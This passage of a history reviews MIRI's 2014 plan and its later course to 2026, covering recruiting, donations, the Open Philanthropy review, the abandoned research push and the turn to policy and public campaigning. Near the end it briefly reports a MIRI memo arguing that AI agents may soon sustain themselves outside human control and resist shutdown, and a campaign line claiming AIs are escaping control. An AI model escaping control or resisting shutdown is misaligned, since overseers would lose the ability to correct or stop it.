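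MIRI did more to enlarge the pool of candidates. Muehlhauser wrote in *MIRI's August 2014 newsletter* that MIRIx had 10 groups in four countries. It had 13 groups in five countries in December and 14 groups by the following March. About 85 people had attended at least one MIRI workshop. About 25 promising researchers had confirmed their interest in an introductory workshop that summer, and few of them had been to a MIRI workshop before. Muehlhauser thought there were several people MIRI might plausibly hire within one or two years. SPARC was a slower way to find hires because most of its students were far too young, though at least one graduate had expressed serious interest in a job.

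Muehlhauser admitted that the growth of the research programme "fell short of my earlier goals". He blamed this mostly on having too few staff to start new recruitment efforts. The explanation fits the record, because MIRI delivered most of the work that its researchers could do by writing, but few of the projects that needed an organiser. In November 2014 it published a research guide by Soares, which the plan had not mentioned. In March 2015 it published a report by LaVictoire that explained Löb's theorem to readers with no background in logic. That month it also opened an online forum for technical discussion to the public, after several months of private use. There is no sign of the tutorials that MIRI had meant to test, improve and take to many cities.

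The nearest equivalent was a series of six introductory workshops between May and August 2015, on decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. By then MIRI had hired two contractors, James Cook to look after MIRIx and Jesse Galef to help organise the summer's workshops. Activity picked up just after they arrived, which gives some support to Muehlhauser's diagnosis.

The cash prizes and journal advertisements had only been possibilities, and MIRI seems to have dropped both. *Communications of the ACM*, one of the journals where MIRI had considered advertising, did print a paper by Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard in September 2014, according to MIRI. MIRI also hosted a well-attended talk by Nick Bostrom at UC Berkeley that month, but nothing suggests that its discussions with the university led to the research collaborations it had hoped for.

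Muehlhauser had planned to release an ebook of the Sequences in 2014. MIRI released it in March 2015 as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, with about 340 of Yudkowsky's posts arranged in six books. This was too late to contribute to recruiting in 2014.

### Money

MIRI raised $1,237,557 in contributions in calendar 2014, or 73% of its $1.7 million target. The target covered March 2014 to March 2015, because gifts from MIRI's winter drives often arrived as late as February. MIRI then switched to calendar-year accounting, so the 2014 total includes January and February 2014, which fell before the target period, and leaves out the same months of 2015.

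This probably makes little difference to the conclusion. To reach the target, MIRI would have needed to raise about $460,000 more in the first two months of 2015 than in the same months of 2014. The winter drive, which ended on 10 January, raised about $200,000, all of which Muehlhauser listed under 2014. He wrote that MIRI had fallen "far short" of the goal.

The total was slightly below that of 2013, but slightly above it if Jed McCaleb's gifts are excluded from both years. At least 45% of the money came from McCaleb, the Thiel Foundation and the three donors who matched gifts to the summer drive. The number of new donors grew strongly, but mostly because of small gifts on the online giving day in May. MIRI had not found the broader group of large donors it would have needed to jump to $1.7 million.

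Muehlhauser explained that soon after setting the goal, MIRI had decided to concentrate on recruiting instead of fundraising, and he still thought this was right. The timing is odd, because he had set the goal in spring and still listed heavy fundraising among the top three aims in June. The choice is hard to judge by its results, because recruiting also fell short. Money did not obviously limit hiring that year, which supports him, but a shortage of staff who could have helped with recruiting or fundraising did limit it. MIRI advertised for a director of development, a research fellow, a science writer and an office manager. In March 2015 Muehlhauser still wrote that more development staff would free his time for the research programme.

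MIRI later said it started "gearing up for growth" in January 2015, when the Puerto Rico conference convinced it that funding for the whole field would improve. Muehlhauser had written seven months earlier that it was time to scale.

### Outreach and strategic research

MIRI did less outreach in 2014, as planned. It published a short book, *Smarter Than Us*, in February. After June it mainly gave talks to effective altruists, answered journalists' questions and ran an online reading group on Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky also continued the Harry Potter story, which Muehlhauser again called surprisingly effective.

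The cut in strategic research is less obvious, since MIRI published 54 expert interviews, 15 analyses and five papers on AI strategy during the year. Interviews even appeared faster than in late 2013. But nearly all of them had begun in 2013 or early 2014, and in the December appeal Muehlhauser listed only five since the summer. He now added a reason he had left out of the plan, which was that MIRI had seen "apparent diminishing returns" from interviews midway through 2014. This suggests that MIRI did not make the cut only to free time for hiring, though he published no measure of the returns.

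Eight of the 15 analyses come from the later part of Muehlhauser's list, so their number did not fall in the same way. Most of those eight were replies to critics or press coverage. MIRI was leaving outreach to others, but as they drew more attention to AI risk, MIRI had more criticism and coverage to reply to.

That attention grew greatly. Bostrom, who directed FHI, published *Superintelligence* in Britain that summer and in the United States in September, and Muehlhauser considered it the best available summary of the problem MIRI existed to solve. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk spoke publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. Musk also joined the advisory boards of CSER and FLI, as Muehlhauser noted in *MIRI's November Newsletter* (2014). In January 2015 more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed an open letter, organised by FLI, that called for research on making AI robust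 and beneficial. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists among the signatories all three founders of DeepMind, Stuart Russell and the president of the field's main professional association. Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015), written for FLI, lists about 15 news outlets that covered the letter. Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research grants. In July MIRI won $299,310 of this, including $250,000 for three years of technical research.

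These events bear out the central assumption behind MIRI's withdrawal, that others would spread the message and do it better. MIRI could hardly have assembled those signatories itself, and it had an agenda to show them because it had spent the autumn working on it. But the growth is not evidence that MIRI's withdrawal helped, because Bostrom's book was nearly finished when Muehlhauser wrote the plan, and Hawking and Musk would presumably have spoken out anyway.

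MIRI's earlier outreach may also deserve part of the credit. Timelines quotes a claim that the Singularity Summit played "a key causal role" in getting the physicist Max Tegmark interested and in the creation of FLI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both CSER and FLI, cited MIRI as a key source of his views on AI risk. If these accounts are right, the outreach MIRI gave up had helped create the organisations that replaced it. Those benefits took years to appear, so a review of a single year's talks, like Muehlhauser's review of 2013, would have missed them.

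The division of labour was also less settled for strategic research. CSER could take on some of this work only once it had researchers, and Muehlhauser (2015) reported in *April 2015 newsletter* that it was still advertising for four research associates. The FHI vacancy in the same newsletter was for work on controlling advanced AI, which was closer to MIRI's own subject. Meanwhile, MIRI was finishing two large strategic studies and contributing articles to AI Impacts, a project on forecasting AI and its effects, while donors' earmarked money lasted.

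## How later strategy updates treated the plan's choices, 2015 to 2026

MIRI's 2014 plan was to build a technical research team and leave most outreach and strategic research to others. MIRI kept building the team until 2020. By 2026 it had largely reversed all three choices and was spending most of its programme money on public communication and policy.

### Building the research team

Nate Soares became executive director on 1 June 2015. Ten days later, exactly a year after Muehlhauser published the plan, Soares took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. MIRI was still focused on mathematics, but when asked which part of reducing existential risk was most neglected, he named policy and international coordination. He wrote that somebody also had to make sure an aligned AI got built, and that an arms race would make that much harder.

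In March 2015 Muehlhauser promised a new strategic plan, but there is no trace of one. The fuller accounts of its work that MIRI listed for donors in September 2016 were a review of 2015 and a strategy update from 2016. The closest thing to a plan for 2015 was Soares's (2015) appeal for that year's summer fundraiser, which set out what MIRI would do at each level of donations. MIRI had three researchers, and two more were about to start. With $250,000 it could hire another one to three. With $500,000 it could expand to ten researchers within a year, and perhaps recruit specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science, to build tools for studying how programs reason about themselves. With $6 million it would start a second team on a different approach.

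The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any previous MIRI fundraiser. That was enough for the ten-researcher plan, but in September 2016 MIRI employed only seven researchers. It also expected to spend less than its 2016 budget because it had hired fewer people than planned. Soares had told donors that money limited MIRI's growth, but the slow hiring suggests that suitable people were at least as scarce as money. The same seems to have been true in 2014.

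By then MIRI had a second agenda, on machine learning, and a new result, logical induction, on one of the six topics from 2014. Logical induction is a method for giving reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before anyone has proved or refuted them. MIRI described it as a promising step towards a "very ambitious" benchmark that Soares had set in 2015, a fully naturalised version of AIXI by 2020. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that stands outside the world it acts on, and a naturalised version would be part of that world. The April 2013 strategy had lacked this kind of test, fixed in advance and with a date. Nothing in MIRI's later accounts suggests that it met the benchmark.

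### The 2016 review

Nobody at the October 2013 meeting discussed whether MIRI's research agenda was a good one. The Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, examined that question in 2016. Its technical advisers and outside academics read a selection of MIRI's recent papers, and one person spent about a hundred hours on them. The advisers disagreed about whether solving the problems on the agenda would make advanced AI safer. Open Philanthropy compared the progress in all the work it had reviewed to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal, but stressed that the grant was not a full endorsement.

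A sceptical reader commenting on MIRI's 2016 appeal noticed that several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for its grant to MIRI, such as MIRI's part in starting SPARC, had little to do with the quality of the research. The reader was also wary of MIRI's suggestion that even experts needed long conversations with its staff to see the value of the work. Open Philanthropy had separately given $5.5 million to a new centre at UC Berkeley.

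A donor who knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics thought the review's assessment of MIRI's progress was quite unfair. The donor argued that much of MIRI's achievement lay in stating problems precisely, after which the solution is sometimes easy, so reviewers who looked mainly at solutions would miss it. Quick progress, they added, is also easier in an established field than in one that still needs foundations. The donor placed MIRI's output closer to that of the most talented Oxford students, but agreed that some of its writing was unclear and remained unconvinced that its agenda would solve AI safety. Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, replied that he had donated for very similar reasons and had reacted to the review in much the same way.

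MIRI added that Open Philanthropy had left out the one paper written for academic publication, on how agents can learn to predict one another. The donor guessed that Open Philanthropy did so because one of its advisers had co-written the paper, which would be a sensible reason.

The donor's point about framing is good, because the 2014 agenda was mainly a set of problems. But Muehlhauser had also called that agenda "highly tractable" and given this as a reason to grow. The review was the closest thing to an independent test of that claim, and MIRI's results did not persuade the reviewers. Open Philanthropy later became more favourable, and in 2017 it began a three-year grant to MIRI, with $1.25 million in the first year. The sceptical reader lost a $1,000 even-odds bet with Carl Shulman that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of the research would be no better.

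The donor also commented on Muehlhauser's decision to put recruiting ahead of building a research field. Two or three years earlier, the donor had thought that interesting mainstream AI researchers was more urgent than MIRI's abstract work, and that MIRI was poorly suited to it. By 2016 other groups were building the field quickly, so the donor thought money for MIRI's unusual approach was better spent than before. If this is right, MIRI put recruiting first when field-building mattered more, but the harm was limited because other groups built the field.

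### The research push that "largely failed"

At the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) announced that it was exploring new research directions alongside agent foundations, the name it now used for the work on the 2014 agenda. It wanted to hire about ten more research staff over two years, mostly software engineers who could turn ideas into programs and test them. MIRI warned that most of what it tried would not work.

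In its current history, MIRI attributes this change to trends in AI funding and progress, which made its leaders more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. Better finances also played a part. Since 2015, MIRI had wanted to run several research programmes once it could afford a larger team, and by December 2017 it had raised about $3.16 million for the year. MIRI said it made the change because circumstances had changed, and it did not call the earlier agenda a mistake.

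MIRI continued its agent foundations research and regrouped the problems under four headings. Decision theory and world-models remained from 2014. A third heading, robust delegation, covered trust in a successor and most of the work on learning human values. The fourth, which was new, covered the many processes with different goals that a single AI system might contain. MIRI wanted to limit how such "subagents" arise.

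MIRI also explained how the research was supposed to help, reasoning backwards from a good outcome:

1. Humanity needs a stable period in which to make decisions about the far future.
2. To reach it, someone has to end the immediate danger of a catastrophe from AI.
3. The likeliest means is a limited AI system that can safely automate a few tasks in science and engineering.
4. To build one, a project needs a lead over its competitors and a detailed understanding of how its system solves problems.
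5. Developers will have that understanding only if they choose suitable designs early.

MIRI worked on the last step and meant to share what it learned with leading developers. This was closer to Karnofsky's 2013 position than to Yudkowsky's plan to "just go do it". But in November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep the results of its new research private by default.

MIRI eventually grew as Muehlhauser had wanted, but mostly after 2017, and the growth largely supported a different kind of research. The figures below come from MIRI's appeals to donors between 2016 and 2025.

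| Year | Spending or budget | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $950,000 | The technical agenda |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | The technical agenda |
| 2016 | $1.73 million | The same, with a second agenda on machine learning |
| 2017 | About $1.9 million | Agent foundations; start of the new push |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Both programmes, with MIRI's largest team |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Smaller research programmes and a search for a new strategy |
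| 2025 | About $7.1 million | Communications and governance |

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Outsiders could not check this judgement because most of the research was private. MIRI was regrouping and looking for plans that might still work. Soares did not say that the 2014 agenda had failed, and MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

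At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote more broadly that research on building far more intelligent AI safely had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and elsewhere. That judgement covers agent foundations, but it is about speed and depends on how soon such AI arrives. Muehlhauser could have been right in 2014 that the problems were tractable, even if the programme he started needed more time than it had.

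MIRI's June 2024 newsletter announced that the agent foundations team was leaving. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own earmarked money, as they had done with AI Impacts, but decided that "parting ways made the most sense". Someone from MIRI commented on LessWrong that the leadership did not have enough hope in this research to keep funding it, though the commenter personally thought it was good that the research existed.

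The decision surprised several readers. MIRI now wanted governments to halt the development of advanced AI, and one reader pointed out that a halt is useful because it gives people time to solve the remaining problems, and asked why MIRI would not at least host people who were trying. Another had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team, because an independent group could raise its own money and choose its own agenda. That group did not come together as hoped. Supporters set up an organisation called AFFINE for several of the former staff, but it received little funding, and the researchers mostly had to apply for money individually.

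In 2014 Muehlhauser put recruiting first partly because only MIRI offered full-time jobs in this research. That was still nearly true ten years later, so when MIRI lost interest in the research, its researchers had no obvious employer to go to. A stronger field outside MIRI would have protected the work better.

### The return to outreach

MIRI made outreach central again in 2023. In a January 2024 strategy update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI would now pursue policy, communications and research, and would probably prioritise policy and communications over research. In a follow-up on communications, MIRI (2024) said its aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

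Bourgon's two main reasons were that MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that its attempts to talk to the public had gone better than it expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and for a week the article was the most visited page on the magazine's website. The release of ChatGPT had made AI a subject of public discussion, and prominent AI scientists had begun to warn of extinction. Bourgon spoke at a US Senate forum where the majority leader began by asking participants how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. One person at MIRI dissented in the announcement, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than a public campaign.

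These reasons again concern changed circumstances, and they are plausible because the audience of 2023, unlike that of 2013, had used ChatGPT. But MIRI had spent the intervening decade talking mainly to technical people, so it had little evidence about how the general public would have reacted earlier. Its leaders were surprised by how reasonable many non-specialists' first reactions were, which suggests they had underrated this audience.

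MIRI has admitted errors when writing about its history. Bourgon wrote that Yudkowsky had been "completely wrong" in the assumption behind MIRI's founding, that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He made no such judgement about the decision to cut outreach. A reader of the June 2024 newsletter raised the idea of a postmortem on the 2013 turn to technical research and linked to the April 2013 post. The same discussion included the suggestion that if MIRI had kept the Singularity Summit, the conference might have grown as LessWrong did and given MIRI a strong platform for advocacy.

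This is speculation, since a conference can also decline, and running one would have taken staff away from research. But it does identify a real drawback. There is no sign that MIRI considered in 2013 what it would be giving up if it later needed a public voice, or that it has reviewed the decision since. In its appeal for the 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research, which leaves out the years of outreach before 2013 and therefore the decision itself.

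The largest product of the new strategy was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list, and interviews with the authors drew millions of views. Reviews were polarised. MIRI reported that members of the US Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but thought it too early to be confident about its effect. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary post named after the book, added that Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy in Congress. (So8res is Soares's user name.)

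In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund brought the total to $3.4 million. More than half the donors were new, and they gave 38% of the $1.8 million. This gives some support to the worry that, under the 2014 plan, MIRI would struggle to attract new donors without popular writing. But early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, together far more than the fundraiser had raised. The two gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

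MIRI has since moved further into mass communication. In June 2026 it announced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) also mentioned a survey of people's views on extinction risk before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard. In 2013 Muehlhauser had no comparable measure of what MIRI's talks achieved.

By November MIRI and a company called Don't Panic had launched a campaign built around a short film and a website that parodies terms and conditions. The site, *Do not accept*, lists things visitors supposedly agree to, beginning with "our AIs are already escaping our control". There were plans for cinema showings and outdoor advertising in New York. In a LessWrong post, *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objected that the film does not define superintelligence or explain why it would lead to extinction, so it mostly persuades people that extinction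 is bad. Another reader replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the basic idea. MIRI's 2025 plans included hiring someone to measure which arguments and formats work, and that person could test which reader is right.

### Strategic research and the organisations MIRI relied on

MIRI never gave up strategic research entirely. In 2016 it still housed Katja Grace's AI Impacts project. MIRI returned to this research fully in 2024 with a technical governance team, which studies how governments could stop the development of superintelligence and check that others have stopped too.

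The team's main result is a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes to halt dangerous advances in AI capability while keeping access to current, safe applications. The team has also studied whether governments could monitor the computing power used for frontier AI, taken part in the working groups on the EU's code of practice, and briefed policymakers. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI planned to turn this work into specific steps that a legislature could take. Most of its 2026 research budget was for governance, and only a small amount of technical alignment research remained.

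The latest memos on MIRI's website are also about strategy. In one, MIRI collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in China as evidence that the country is willing to negotiate. In another, it argues that AI agents will probably soon be able to support themselves outside human control, so nobody could simply switch them off.

MIRI had meant to leave most of this work to FHI, which closed in April 2024. The closure shows a risk in the 2014 plan, which had no provision for losing the organisation to which it assigned the most work. The closure cannot explain MIRI's change of course, which began in 2023, and MIRI did not give it as a reason. FLI still does both outreach and policy work. In September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls at the United Nations for countries to coordinate and control the pace of AI development, but asked for practical measures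 to follow.

MIRI's usual explanation for taking strategic work back was that governments now seemed willing to listen and a halt looked more achievable than a technical solution. The governance team now hires researchers and mentors junior ones from outside MIRI, which is close to what Wei Dai urged in 2013.
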